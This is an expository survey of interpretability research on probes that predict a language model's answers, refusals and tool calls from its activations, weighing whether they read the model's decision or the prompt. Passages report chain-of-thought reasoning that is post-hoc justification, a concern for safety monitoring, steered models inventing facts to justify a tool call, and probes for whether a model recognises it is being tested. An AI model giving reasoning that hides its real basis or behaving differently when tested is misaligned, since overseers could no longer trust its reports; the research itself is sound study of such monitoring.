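# Predicting a Language Model's Behavior from Its Activations: Telling the Model's Own Decision from the Prompt

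## What a probe predicts and why the prompt gets in the way

A large language model is a neural network that continues text. To get from input to output, it computes many intermediate numbers, called activations. One common way to study them is to train a probe, a small and usually linear classifier, to predict some label from the activations while the model itself stays unchanged. The first probes, in the mid-2010s, mostly predicted linguistic facts about the input, such as a word's part of speech. Later probes predict the model's behavior, such as whether it will answer yes or no, refuse, or answer correctly. They make these predictions before the model writes its first word, often with high accuracy.

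Researchers disagree about what a probe's prediction shows. If the prompt alone determines the answer, a probe can predict it well by recognizing the kind of question, whether or not the model has decided anything.

### From the prompt to the first word

A model splits its text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on model internals, describes each layer as making two additions to a running total. An attention module brings in information from other token positions, and then a small feed-forward network transforms what has arrived at each position. The vector that leaves a layer is the starting vector plus everything added up to that point.

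Attention in these models doesn't let a position use later tokens, so only the last token of the prompt has access to the whole prompt. Behavior probes usually take their activations there. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (Kazei, 2026) gives the dimensions of one small model, Qwen3-1.7B, which has 28 layers and uses 2,048 numbers per position. For each question, a single pass over the prompt produces 29 vectors at the last token, counting the one that enters the first layer. A linear map turns the final vector into a score for each of about 152,000 possible next tokens. The software picks one, appends it to the text and runs the model again to get the next one.

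Greedy decoding, also called temperature zero, always takes the token with the highest score, so a given prompt yields the same answer every time. Sampling draws a token at random according to the model's probabilities, so the same prompt may yield yes on one run and no on the next, even though the activations at its last token are the same. Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, point out that this randomness limits any predictor of the outcome, because a probe can learn how likely a correct answer is but not which token a particular draw will produce.

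Many models also write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before the final answer, and the outcome can change at any token of it. In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) used a probe to predict the final answer before the reasoning began. One of their prompts asked whether a sentence about the footballer Kylian Mbappé was plausible, listed two options and ended with "Let's think step by step:". The probe made its prediction from the activations at that colon.

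### How a probe learns and how researchers score it

Alain and Bengio (2016) introduced the term "probe" in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, where they trained a separate linear classifier on each layer of a network. A linear probe multiplies each number in the activation vector by a weight and adds up the results, so it measures only whether a flat boundary separates the classes at the layer it is trained on.

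The recipe that Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues used is about as simple as a probe gets. They ran a model on thousands of trivia questions, stored the activations at each question's last token, let the model answer, and marked every answer right or wrong. They then averaged the vectors for the questions the model got right and, separately, for those it got wrong. The difference between the two averages, *w*, is a direction in the space of activations. For a new question with activation vector *h*, the score is

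(*h* − *μ*) · *w* / ‖*w*‖

where *μ* is the midpoint between the two averages. A higher score means that the vector lies further toward the side of the correct answers. About 160 questions were enough for a robust probe, and 2,560 matched the result from the full training set of 48,540.

A probe has to be tested on questions it did not train on, because with 2,048 numbers per question and a few hundred questions, a classifier can almost always find a boundary that fits its training examples. Kazei had 784 questions and compressed each vector to 16 numbers before fitting the probe.

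Accuracy overstates how good a probe is when one answer dominates. If a model says yes 95 times in 100, a probe that always predicts yes is 95% accurate. Many papers therefore report AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen positive case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one, with ties counting half. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.0. AUROC also doesn't require choosing a cut-off.

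### Where a good score can come from

Before the software picks the first token, the activations depend only on the prompt and the model's weights, so they hold no extra information for someone who has both. A probe's accurate predictions can come from any of three sources, or from a mixture of them.

The first possible source is surface features, which are properties of the prompt such as length, topic or vocabulary that anyone can check without doing the task. Activations carry traces of these because the model has to represent the words in the prompt. In Kazei's data, Qwen3-1.7B refused only questions about events after its training data ended, and nearly all of those questions name a year, so a probe could predict refusals fairly well from the year alone. The second possible source is the model's own computation. The model may have failed to retrieve a fact and shifted toward a refusal,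 and the vector at the last token would reflect that. The third is the probe itself. Belinkov (2021) warns in *Probing Classifiers*, a critical review of the method, that a probe may memorize its training data, so that its accuracy reflects its own capacity. Control tasks, which use random labels, are designed to detect this.

The central worry, as Kazei puts it, is that "the hidden state encodes the prompt, which encodes the answer." A high probe score alone does not rule this out.

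### Two hundred prompts

In a made-up case, a model answers 200 prompts, 100 of which contain a certain word. It answers yes to 90 of the 100 prompts with the word and no to 90 of the 100 without it. A rule that checks only for the word would predict 180 of the 200 answers correctly, without any access to the model.

Its AUROC is also 0.90. The 100 yes cases and 100 no cases form 10,000 pairs of one yes and one no. In 8,100 pairs, only the yes prompt has the word, so the rule ranks the pair correctly. In 100 pairs, only the no prompt has it, so the rule ranks the pair incorrectly. The other 1,800 pairs are ties, because both prompts have the word or both lack it. Ties count half, so the total is 8,100 plus 900, or 9,000 out of 10,000.

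A probe that predicts the model's answer with 92% accuracy gets only four more prompts right than the rule, so its accuracy reveals less about the model than it would seem to on its own. Four prompts are also weak evidence that the probe is better than the rule. Even if the probe corrected four of the rule's mistakes and introduced none, coin flips on those four prompts would do as well one time in sixteen.

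The model may be answering yes *because* of the word. The rule then describes the model's behavior fairly well, and a probe that detects the word detects a real cause, but we could learn the same thing by searching the text.

The place to look for more is inside each group of 100. There the word is constant, so the rule gives every prompt the same score and its AUROC is exactly 0.5. If the probe still ranks the yes prompts above the no prompts, it has something that the word does not supply. (It might be a second word. Holding one feature fixed removes only that feature.)

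The arithmetic is general. Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, writes it as

pooled AUROC = λ × within-group AUROC + (1 − λ) × between-group AUROC

where λ is the share of positive–negative pairs whose two members come from the same group. In the example λ is 0.18. A probe that ranked 80% of the within-group pairs correctly, and did no better than the rule on the rest, would lift the pooled score only from 0.90 to about 0.95. So the pooled score is high without any within-group signal, and it barely moves when a strong one appears.

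In real data sets λ is usually much smaller, because each group is a single question or task that the model attempted several times. *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (2026), which tests how well a model's token-level certainty predicts correct reasoning, found that on average 99% of the pairs compared attempts at different questions. One certainty measure scored 0.799 when all questions were pooled and 0.583 among attempts at the same question.

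In *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction*, Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues (2026) give what is essentially a real version of the 200 prompts. They took two programming tasks that an AI agent had tried ten times each, succeeding nine times on one and once on the other. A predictor given only the task's identity gets an AUROC of 0.900 over the twenty runs, but 0.500 within either task. Bulut found the same pattern with an actual probe, trained on activations from the first four tokens of a model's reasoning about math problems. Its AUROC was 0.849 when runs from all problems were pooled, but 0.496 among runs of the same problem, measured on the 22 problems with enough successes and failures to compare.

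Medical statisticians face the same problem with heart disease risk scores, which can rank patients well just by tracking their age. *Covariate-adjusted measures of discrimination for survival data* addresses this by comparing only patients of the same age. *Estimating Uncertainty of Omnimodal Large Language Models via External Omnimodal Embeddings* (2026) notes that when groups are pooled, the method with the better overall score can even be the worse one within every group.

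### Choice, correctness and the question itself

Part of the disagreement about probes comes from conflating three things a probe can predict. The first is the model's choice, such as whether it will say yes or no, or answer or refuse. The second is whether its answer will be correct. The third is a property of the prompt, such as its topic or how hard people find it, which doesn't depend on any model.

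Whether an answer is correct depends on the world as well as on the model. An early version of Kazei's question set asked for the half-life of the muon, a subatomic particle, but the answer key gave its mean lifetime. Fixing such a mistake can change an answer's grade from correct to wrong without changing any of the model's activations. Kazei argues that a model about to refuse must encode the refusal somewhere, because its own computation produces it, but that the model need not represent whether its answer matches the facts.

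Kazei trained probes for all three kinds of label on the same model and compared each probe with the best of several predictors that did not use the activations. These predictors used the question's words, simple text statistics and, in some cases, labels from the person who compiled the questions.

| What the probe predicts | Probe accuracy | Best predictor without activations | Difference (points) |
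|---|---|---|---|
| Choice: refusal or wrong answer | 89.4% | 82.0% | 7.4 |
| Correctness of the answer | 82.4% | 80.0% | 2.4 |
| Property of the prompt: event before or after the training cutoff | 98.2% | 95.2% | 3.0 |

The most accurate probe is the least informative about the model, because its label depends on the date of an event, which is a fact about the question. The model's decisions don't affect this label, yet the probe still beats the text predictors by three points, presumably because they are crude. A margin of that size over a crude baseline is therefore weak evidence of a decision. The 2.4-point margin for correctness is smaller than the spread between test rounds. The 7.4-point margin for refusal looks more substantial, and it persists among the 393 refusals and wrong answers on post-cutoff questions, where the probe was right 87.0% of the time and the best text predictor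 77.4%.

The labels also overlap, which makes them easy to mix up. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues, 2026) trained probes on activations from before the answer to predict how hard contest math problems are for human students, which is a property of the prompt, and how often the model itself solves them over 5 or 50 sampled answers. The rank correlation between prediction and truth was 0.83 to 0.87 for human difficulty and only 0.40 to 0.64 for the model's success rate. A probe for the model's success can therefore get part of its score by detecting human difficulty, which is easier to extract.

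When a model is mostly right, its choices also overlap with the correct answers. On one of Cox and colleagues' tasks, spotting anachronisms in statements about history, Gemma 2 9B was right 87.8% of the time. Someone who knew only the true answers could therefore predict its choices with an AUROC of roughly 0.88. The probe reached 0.999, so it must also have predicted most of the model's mistakes, which the true answers alone would not allow. It may, however, have used surface features of the prompts to do so.

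There are three competing interpretations of such results. The first is that probes pick up a decision the model has already made, and the second is that they mostly pick up the question. The third is that the important measure is how easily a simple classifier can extract the answer from the activations compared with the raw prompt. Five tests help distinguish these interpretations: control tasks with random labels, predictors given only the prompt, probes on other models given the same prompt, prompts matched on features that could reveal the answer, and repeated answers to the same prompt.

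## The view that probes read a decision already made

The first interpretation is that a language model often settles its answer while it processes the prompt, and a probe at the last token detects that answer. Cox and colleagues call such an answer pre-committed, and they call the reasoning that follows post-hoc because it comes too late to determine the outcome. They expect this behavior because a model that can answer an easy question in a single pass over the prompt gains little from deriving the answer again in writing, and it may become less accurate if a slip in the reasoning leads it to abandon a confident answer. The view matters for safety monitoring because someone who reads a chain of thought to learn why a model chose as it did may be reading a justification of a choice the model had already made.

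### Answers that come before the reasoning

Cox and colleagues tested five models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters, two from the Gemma 2 family and three from the Qwen 2.5 family. The models answered four kinds of yes-or-no questions: whether a sentence contains an anachronism, whether an action is socially acceptable, whether a sentence about sports is plausible, and whether a conclusion follows from a few premises about how things are ordered. For each task, the researchers trained the probe on 500 questions and tested it on another 500. The probe was again a difference between two averages, here the average activations for questions the model went on to answer yes and for those it went on to answer no. The researchers shuffled which answer was option A and which was B, so the probe could not succeed by predicting a letter.

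| Task | Average accuracy without reasoning | Average accuracy with reasoning | Probe AUROC across the five models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anachronisms | 78.4% | 79.6% | 0.988–1.000 |
| Social acceptability | 85.8% | 85.6% | 0.993–0.998 |
| Sports | 72.2% | 81.5% | 0.808–0.961 |
| Logical deduction | 68.6% | 78.2% | 0.688–0.878 |

The AUROC was above 0.9 in 14 of the 20 combinations of model and task. The authors take the weak scores on logical deduction as evidence for their view. A puzzle about three books on a shelf determines its correct answer just as fully as a sentence about an iPhone at Iwo Jima does, so a probe that could compute whatever the prompt determines should do well on both. The probes do worst on the puzzles, where written reasoning helps the models most, and the authors conclude that the models have not yet computed the answer when the probe is applied.

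This argument has some force. The three best models solved 83% to 90% of the puzzles with reasoning, so someone who knew the solutions could have predicted those models' answers with an AUROC of roughly 0.83 to 0.90. The probes for the same models scored 0.69 to 0.88, so a linear probe evidently doesn't solve the puzzles on its own.

The authors also took 50 correct answers for each model and task, replaced the reasoning with an ellipsis, and had the model answer immediately. In 18 of the 20 model-task combinations, the model changed its answer in at most 20% of cases.

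The differences between tasks don't fit the argument neatly, however. Reasoning raised average accuracy by almost the same amount on sports (9.4 points) and logical deduction (9.7 points), yet the average AUROC was 0.91 on sports and 0.75 on logical deduction. Within logical deduction, the expected pattern reverses. Gemma 2 9B gained 24 points from reasoning and had the highest probe score, while Gemma 2 2B gained nothing and had the lowest.

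In the removal test, Qwen 2.5 3B kept its answer on all 50 puzzles when the researchers removed its reasoning, so it could evidently reach those answers without writing anything out. Yet its probe scored only 0.690. A low score may mean that the model hasn't decided yet, that it holds the answer in a form this simple probe can't extract, or that its answers are partly random, since the researchers sampled them at a temperature of 0.7.

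A model can still change its answer even when a probe scores highly at predicting it. When the researchers replaced the models' own reasoning with misleading reasoning, the models changed between 52% and 78% of their answers about anachronisms, the task on which the probes were nearly perfect. On that task, the probe predicts at most a strong initial leaning, which the model usually keeps if nothing contradicts it.

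### Choosing to call a tool

Many models can call tools by sending a structured request to another program, such as a weather service. Researchers can therefore try to predict a model's actions and not just its answers. In experiments on Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B, two models trained to reason at length before they respond, linear probes predicted with high confidence whether the model would call a tool, in some cases before it had written any reasoning.

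The same experiments used steering, which means adding a vector to a model's activations while it runs. Steering along the probe's direction, toward or away from a call, flipped between 7% and 79% of the decisions, depending on the model and the benchmark.

The reasoning often adapted to the new choice. One user asked for a unisex salon in Pleasanton, and the model had a search tool that took a city name. Without steering, it called the tool after five sentences. When steered away from a call, it wrote nearly three times as much, mostly about whether the tool also needed a state, and then asked the user for more details. On one benchmark, Qwen3-4B tended to make up missing facts, default values or user intentions to support a call when it was steered toward one. Two AI judges agreed on how the response had changed in 58 of the flipped cases, and they found this kind of invention in 53 of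 those. These results are what one would expect if the model makes its choice before it reasons.

The probes became less accurate over roughly the first 5% to 10% of the reasoning and recovered later. This fits the view less well. If the model had already made its decision and simply kept it, it is not obvious why the decision should become harder to extract as soon as the reasoning starts.

*LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (2026) takes a similar position, as its title suggests. It uses a linear probe on activations from all layers to predict, before the model responds, whether a task requires a tool. It then begins the model's reply with a short sentence that points toward a tool call or a direct answer. But this probe predicts whether the model *should* call a tool. The method can improve the model's choices only where the model would otherwise have chosen differently, so the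 probe can't simply be reading a choice already made. At most, it shows that the activations contain information the model doesn't fully use.

### A probe that works on new kinds of questions

A probe might also score well because of quirks in one data set. To test this, Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues trained their correctness probe on trivia questions and applied it unchanged to five other sets. Three were sets of factual questions, one each on which country a city is in, when a notable person was born, and who won an Olympic event. The other two were simple arithmetic and GSM8K, a collection of math word problems. They did this for six models with 7 to 70 billion parameters.

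They also trained a second predictor for comparison, which did not use the activations. Its input was an embedding of each question, a list of 3,072 numbers that a separate OpenAI model produces to represent a text's meaning, and it learned to predict whether the language model would answer correctly.

| Test questions | AUROC of the probe | AUROC of the classifier on question embeddings |
|---|---|---|
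| Trivia (used for training) | 0.734–0.826 | 0.759–0.852 |
| Cities | 0.732–0.880 | 0.663–0.710 |
| Birth years | 0.680–0.825 | 0.583–0.723 |
| Olympic medals | 0.586–0.770 | 0.568–0.638 |
| Arithmetic | 0.782–0.858 | 0.337–0.528 |
| GSM8K | 0.499–0.601 | 0.558–0.598 |

On trivia, the embedding classifier, which does not use activations, beat the probe for five of the six models. On cities, birth years and arithmetic, the probe beat it for every model. The authors infer that the classifier had learned accidental patterns in the trivia questions, while the probe had found a signal of the model's own competence that is not in the question's meaning. They add that questions a model answered with "I don't know" usually had very low probe scores, so the probe partly tracks a choice and not only correctness.

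The transfer makes it unlikely that the probe relies only on quirks of the trivia set. But the probe could still rely on a property that questions in many datasets share, such as how famous the person or place they ask about is. Among the birth-year questions that Mistral 7B answered correctly, those about Charles Darwin and Albert Einstein had the highest probe scores. Fame should affect a model's accuracy on any set of factual questions. It should matter much less for math word problems, and the probe fails on those.

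An embedding presumably reflects fame as well, so the competitor's poor transfer is still some evidence. But the probe and the competitor differed in classifier as well as input. The probe used a difference of averages, while the competitor used logistic regression or boosted decision trees, which can fit many more accidental patterns. For Llama 3.1 8B, the trees were better than logistic regression on trivia (0.896 against 0.852) but worse on birth years (0.560 against 0.630). That suggests part of the gap comes from the type of classifier. Applying the difference of averages to the embeddings would have separated the effect of the classifier from that of the input.

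The authors also found limits to how general the signal is. They trained a separate probe on each of the smaller data sets, and the probes' directions were mostly unrelated to one another. They suspect that some of these probes learned cues specific to their data set. The probe trained on trivia, which covers many subjects, transferred best.

### When the prompt settles the answer

The harder problem for this view is that a probe may predict a model's answer well without reading a decision. In Cox and colleagues' data, the best evidence that the probes capture more than the truth about each sentence is probably that the anachronism probe for Gemma 2 9B also predicted most of the model's mistakes. But if a model calls every sentence that mentions a modern gadget an anachronism, someone who looks only for gadgets will predict both its mistakes and its correct answers.

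The same point weakens the contrast between tasks. "iPhone" and "Iwo Jima" are conspicuous words, and a classifier could learn that such combinations usually lead to a yes. In the logic puzzles, the same words appear whether or not the conclusion follows, and the answer depends on how they are arranged. A predictor given only the prompt would probably do well on anachronisms and badly on logical deduction, just as the probes did. Cox and colleagues report no such predictor in the paper or its appendices, so their results can't distinguish an answer the model computed early from one that is easy to guess from the wording.

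Tool-calling benchmarks tie the outcome to the prompt even more closely. *When2Call* (2025) notes that the BFCL benchmark has an "Irrelevance" category in which none of the available tools is correct. Any sensible model will decline to call one. In one item from the steering experiments on Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B, the user wanted an application's name and version, but the tools only managed access permissions and retrieved projects or analyses. The probe put the probability of a call at less than one in 100 million. In another item, the user asked about the weather in Quintana Roo, the model had a weather tool, and the probability was 1.00. Anyone who compared the request with the list of tools would have predicted the same. According to *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models* (2026), a sentence encoder given only the request does about as well as the activations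 at identifying which tool the request calls for.

A probe can even predict a choice when the model has barely begun to make it. In *How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?*, Gong, Han and colleagues (2026) wrote 500 pairs of coding prompts for Qwen3-8B. The prompts in each pair differed only in one verb, so one might begin "Save the function body" and the other "Explore the function body". The researchers kept pairs in which the first prompt led to a tool call and the second to a text reply, so the choice always changed with the verb.

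A probe at the last token distinguished the two versions with an AUROC above 0.9 from the first layer on. But along the direction that controls the call later in the network, the two versions hardly differed in the first fifteen layers, and the gap grew sharply only in layers 20 to 23. The early probe predicted the choice by detecting the kind of verb. Its score alone would not have shown that the computation controlling the call happened later.

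Comparing a probe with the text can also support the view. In *Why2Speak*, Mendi and Bent (2026) had Qwen3-8B follow a group conversation and decide whether to speak or stay silent. When the model reasoned first, a probe applied before the reasoning had an AUROC of 0.664, against 0.631 for a classifier that used only the words of the conversation. The probe was no better three quarters of the way through the reasoning, but reached 0.976 at the end. Mendi and Bent also trained a version of the model to decide immediately, and for that version the probe scored 0.997 before the decision, against 0.621 for the classifier. The words were about equally informative in both cases, so they can't explain why the probe did so much better before an immediate decision than before reasoning.

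This is the comparison that the argument from logical deduction lacks, and it suggests that the timing of a decision can really show up in the activations. It is less surprising than it looks, though. When a model decides immediately, its next token is the decision, and because that token's score is itself a linear function of the final vector, a linear probe there should recover the choice almost perfectly. The bold form of the view concerns decisions that a model makes before a long stretch of reasoning, and here the probe barely beat a simple word count. (On full conversations, as opposed to shortened ones, Mendi and Bent did find a modest signal beyond the text.)

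### What steering adds

Steering, unlike prediction, can rule out the possibility that the probe's direction merely accompanies the answer without helping to produce it. Cox and colleagues took questions that a model had answered correctly and pushed its activations toward the opposite answer at every token after the prompt. For comparison, they pushed the activations equally far in random directions at right angles to the probe's in other runs. Pushing along the probe's direction flipped more answers than random pushes did in all five models. The random pushes also flipped some answers, but their effect generally leveled off around 50%, the rate that guessing would produce on balanced yes-or-no questions.

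The prompt stayed the same, so the change in the answer must have come from the change in the activations. In one case the steered model wrote that Lionel Messi is a basketball player and then gave the answer that this false premise supported. In others it stated true premises and drew a conclusion that contradicted them. The authors take the second pattern as a sign that the direction can affect the answer without acting through the written reasoning. But they concede that they were still steering the model when it wrote its final answer, so the steering may have directly influenced its choice of that word.

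Even a clean version of this steering experiment would not show that the probe had found a decision rather than a description of the question. Suppose a direction represents "this sentence is implausible". The model computes it from the sentence, so a probe along that direction describes the input. The model also uses it to choose an answer, so steering along it would change the answer even though the direction describes the question.

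Cox and colleagues accept that their probes recover concepts of this kind, such as plausibility or temporal consistency, rather than a feature that means "my answer is A". They passed each probe's direction through the model's output map to see which tokens it favored. For anachronisms, "impossible" was among the top five tokens in several models, and for social acceptability the lists included "unacceptable" and "inappropriate". They still think it reasonable to call such a concept the pre-committed answer when an observer could infer the answer from it. This definition is coherent but very broad. In the made-up case of the 200 prompts, a feature that only registered the telltale word would nearly qualify, because an observer could use it to guess the answer correctly nine times in ten.

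The vector that Gong and colleagues found comes closer to what people usually mean by a decision. At layer 24, adding it made the model call a tool on every prompt with a verb like "explore", and subtracting it prevented the call on every prompt with a verb like "save". The vector does more than register particular verbs, because it also changed the model's behavior in long customer-service exchanges that were not built around any verb. There it induced a call in 70.0% of the turns where the model would have replied in text, and suppressed 36.7% of the calls the model would have made. Random vectors of the same length changed 0.0% and 1.5%, respectively.

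Even so, the prompt can largely determine the choice that this vector controls. In a separate test, when asked to "review", the model called the available tool 4% of the time if the tool wrote files and 100% of the time if it submitted reviews. The choice depends on whether the request fits the tool, which a careful reader can judge from the prompt. Steering identifies a step through which the prompt affects the choice, but it doesn't measure whether the activations at that step predict the choice better than the prompt does.

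A probe can also predict a model's answers well without giving control over them. Cox and colleagues repeated their experiments on GPT-OSS-20B, a model trained to reason before answering. Its probes were considerably weaker on every task except anachronisms, where the AUROC still exceeded 0.9. Yet even on that task, steering along the probe's direction flipped hardly any more answers than steering in a random direction. Cox and colleagues suspect that such models rely more on what they write during their reasoning. The steering method may also be too weak for this model, since steering flipped many decisions in other reasoning models in the experiments on tool calls.

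## The view that probes mostly read the question

The second interpretation is that probes predict well mostly by detecting what kind of question the model was asked. Suppose a model gets most science questions right and most history questions wrong. A probe that recognizes history questions will predict many of those mistakes without detecting anything about the model's knowledge of the particular question.

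Seo, Lee and Yeo (2025), in *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts*, make this argument about probes that predict whether a model will answer a factual question correctly (many papers call a wrong answer a hallucination). They divide the information in an activation vector into two kinds. Question-side information is what different models could share after reading the same question, such as its topic or whether it is a yes-or-no question. Model-side information is specific to one model, such as whether it has stored the fact it needs and how confident it is. In their terms, a predictor shows self-awareness only to the extent that it uses model-side information.

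They imagine a model that knows little history but does know about Abraham Lincoln. A person with the same gaps would notice that a question about Lincoln is an exception. A predictor that relies on the topic would predict that the model will answer it incorrectly, as it does for other history questions.

Because of this distinction, they reject SelfAware, a data set that tests whether a model can recognize unanswerable questions. One of its questions is "Do you like to go to the mountains?" The correct label is "unanswerable" for a small model, a large model or a person, so the label carries no information about what any of them knows.

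### Shortcuts in the question

Incomplete answer keys create one kind of shortcut. One question in the ParaRel data set is what field Daniel Bernoulli worked in. The key accepts only "physics", although he also worked in mathematics and medicine, so a model that correctly answers "mathematics" is marked wrong. If many questions about people's fields have this flaw, a predictor can do well by forecasting a wrong answer for every question of that type. Kazei's muon question had a similar fault.

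Even when the answer key is correct, a question's topic can help predict whether a model will answer correctly. On ParaRel, the success rate of LLaMA-3-8B, the main model Seo and colleagues studied, tends toward 0% or 100% depending on the topic, so knowing the topic is often enough for a good guess.

The type of question matters because a guess is right about half the time on a yes-or-no question but almost never on an open one. On Mintaka, another set of factual questions, LLaMA-3-8B correctly answered 72.8% of the yes-or-no questions but only 40.1% of those with numerical answers.

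The same problem occurs outside trivia. Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, examined probes meant to detect whether a model recognizes that it is being tested. In the data set used to score these probes, the "testing" items are synthetic multiple-choice questions and the "deployment" items are real user requests, so their form alone is largely enough to tell them apart.

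### Subtracting what the question gives away

Nobody is likely to find every shortcut by hand, so Seo and colleagues estimate the shortcuts' combined effect with a measure they call the Approximate Question-side Effect. LLaMA-3-8B answers a set of questions, and the researchers mark each answer right or wrong. They then train a probe to predict these marks from the model's activations at the point where the answer begins. The probe is a small three-layer neural network, so it can learn more complicated patterns than a linear probe.

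They then use Sentence-BERT, a small encoder, to produce an embedding of each question. It has 22.7 million parameters, about 350 times fewer than LLaMA-3-8B. They assume that a model this small can recognize a question's topic and type but stores few facts. They train a second classifier of the same design to predict LLaMA's marks from these embeddings, and call its AUROC the Approximate Question-side Effect. They subtract this from the probe's AUROC to estimate how much the model-side information contributes.

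The encoder has no access to LLaMA's processing of the question at hand, but the classifier is trained on thousands of LLaMA's right and wrong answers, so it learns how often LLaMA is right on each kind of question. The paper describes the encoder's prediction as involving no information about LLaMA, which is therefore not quite right.

On ParaRel, the encoder's classifier reached an AUROC of 0.826 and the probe 0.888, which leaves about 0.06 to attribute to the model. The researchers then tried to remove some of the shortcuts. They dropped yes-or-no and numerical questions from Mintaka, and questions that compare two options from HotpotQA. To control for topic, they trained both classifiers on some topics and tested them on others, so a success rate learned for one topic no longer helped. They also used Explain, a set of requests to explain a person, place or work, which call for longer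 answers.

| Questions | Encoder AUROC | Probe AUROC | Remainder (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ParaRel | 0.826 | 0.888 | 6.2 |
| ParaRel, new topics | 0.576 | 0.703 | 12.8 |
| Mintaka | 0.667 | 0.771 | 10.4 |
| Mintaka, without yes-or-no and numerical questions | 0.641 | 0.757 | 11.6 |
| Mintaka, without those questions and on new topics | 0.616 | 0.728 | 11.2 |
| HotpotQA | 0.701 | 0.806 | 10.4 |
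| HotpotQA, without comparisons | 0.554 | 0.732 | 17.8 |
| Explain | 0.694 | 0.847 | 15.3 |
| Explain, new topics | 0.619 | 0.686 | 6.7 |

(The remainders follow from the two scores in each row. For the original Mintaka and HotpotQA sets, the paper prints 8.5 and 12.2, which don't match its own main scores.)

The view that probes mostly read the question is fair for the four original data sets, where the encoder accounts for between 56% and 84% of the probe's gain over guessing. But the encoder's share falls to 37% on ParaRel's new topics and to 23% on HotpotQA without comparisons. The question's contribution to a probe's score evidently depends a lot on which questions the researchers chose.

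The probe's own score also fell under every control, by up to 18 points on ParaRel. Seo and colleagues conclude that much of the performance reported in earlier papers came from shortcuts. *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (2025) offers the same explanation for detectors that fail on new data sets. This is plausible, but a drop on new topics doesn't prove it, because a probe might have found real signs of knowledge that differ between books and geography.

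A simpler predictor suggests that some model-side information was available. The researchers told LLaMA to answer in one word and averaged the probabilities of its top candidates for the first token. This confidence measure did far worse than the probe on ParaRel's familiar topics (0.692 against 0.888) but better on the new ones (0.731 against 0.703). The probe seems to have learned to rely on topic, which worked well in training, at the expense of a signal that carries over better to new topics. However, the confidence measure did worse than the probe on Explain in both conditions, so it may only work for short answers.

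### What the subtraction assumes

Subtracting one score from another measures the model's contribution only if the two kinds of information add up. They can't always do so in AUROC, because it cannot exceed 1.0. On ParaRel, LLaMA's confidence under an ordinary prompt, which the authors regard as mostly model-side, had an AUROC of 0.710, or 21 points above guessing. The encoder was 33 points above guessing. If these contributions added up, a predictor that used both would have an AUROC of 1.036, which is impossible, so the two sources must overlap.

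Where the question-side and model-side information overlap, the subtraction gives all the credit to the question. The paper presents its measure as a case of Shapley analysis, a method from game theory for dividing credit among contributors. A full Shapley value averages each contributor's gain over every order of adding them, but the Approximate Question-side Effect always adds the question first. The remainder therefore understates how well the model-side information would predict on its own.

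The error can also go the other way. A given level of confidence may mean little on a yes-or-no question and a lot on an open-ended one. A probe that has both the confidence and the question type can use the type to interpret the confidence, and the subtraction would attribute the resulting gain to the model even though it depends on both.

The ceiling also affects comparisons between data sets. Seo and colleagues take the larger remainders on the controlled sets as a sign that the predictors use more model-side information when shortcuts are weaker. On ParaRel the remainder doubled, but the most the probe could gain over the encoder also rose, from 17 points on the original questions to 42 on the new topics. As a share of that possible gain, the remainder fell from 35% to 30%. On Explain the same share fell from 50% to 17%, so the ceiling can't explain the loss there.

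The small encoder may also miss features of the question that matter. The subtraction then attributes whatever it misses to the model, which makes the model's contribution look too large. One such feature may be how well known the question's subject is. *LLM-Independent Adaptive RAG* (2025), a study of when a model should look facts up, uses features such as how many views the people and things in a question attract. In *Popular but Wrong* (2025), the strongest of three correlates of a model's accuracy was how often the question's subject and the answer appear together. An encoder with 22.7 million parameters probably represents such frequencies only roughly.

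Fame also shows a weakness in the distinction between question and model. A person's fame doesn't depend on LLaMA, but it is closely related to how often the name appeared in LLaMA's training data, which is a fact about the model. In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) reduced factual questions to their names and nouns, gave each model only this list, and trained probes on the resulting activations. Depending on the data set, these probes kept 54% to 75% of the gain over guessing achieved by probes trained on the full questions. We would expect this if probes mainly detect well-known subjects. But the model processed the names, so the probes may have picked up its familiarity with them, which counts as model-side information under Seo and colleagues' definition.

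Finally, the encoder may have learned some of the same facts as LLaMA. Its vectors could then indicate which questions are easy to answer from memory, and the subtraction would remove part of the model-side signal along with the question-side signal, leaving too small a remainder. The authors don't name the exact encoder. The listed training data for Hugging Face's *all-MiniLM-L6-v2*, a common sentence encoder of the same size, includes TriviaQA and Natural Questions, two collections of factual questions with answers.

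The facts an encoder learns would probably correlate with those LLaMA learns, even if the two were trained on entirely different data, because some facts are more widespread than others. Ashuach and colleagues found that two language models were either both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions. *Generalized Correctness Models* (2025) reports that predictors of correctness carry over from one model to another, partly because similar tasks are difficult for different models.

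A larger encoder wouldn't solve this, because it would miss less of the question but also know more facts. When Ashuach and colleagues used an embedding model with 8 billion parameters, probes on the models' own activations did only slightly better than it on factual questions, although they did better than probes on other models' activations on questions where the models' results differed. The embedding model may have come close by representing the questions better or by knowing more of the answers, and we can't tell which from its score alone.

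Some evidence against the view also comes from cases where text comparison fails. Hussain and Kantarcioglu (2026), in *PARALLAX*, found that probes applied to finished answers reached an AUROC of about 0.91 on a data set where the paper's text-based score did no better than chance. But that score only compares the wording of correct and incorrect answers, so it would not detect that a model does badly on a particular topic.

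### Taking the text away

Another way to test the view is to remove the most predictive words and see whether the probe still works. When researchers did this in *The Illusion of Intent*, the AUROC of probes for malicious requests fell from 1.0 to below 0.10. This shows a heavy dependence on vocabulary, but the result is odd. A score that far below 0.5 means the probe almost always ranked harmless requests as more malicious than malicious ones, so something in the altered prompts still separated the two groups.

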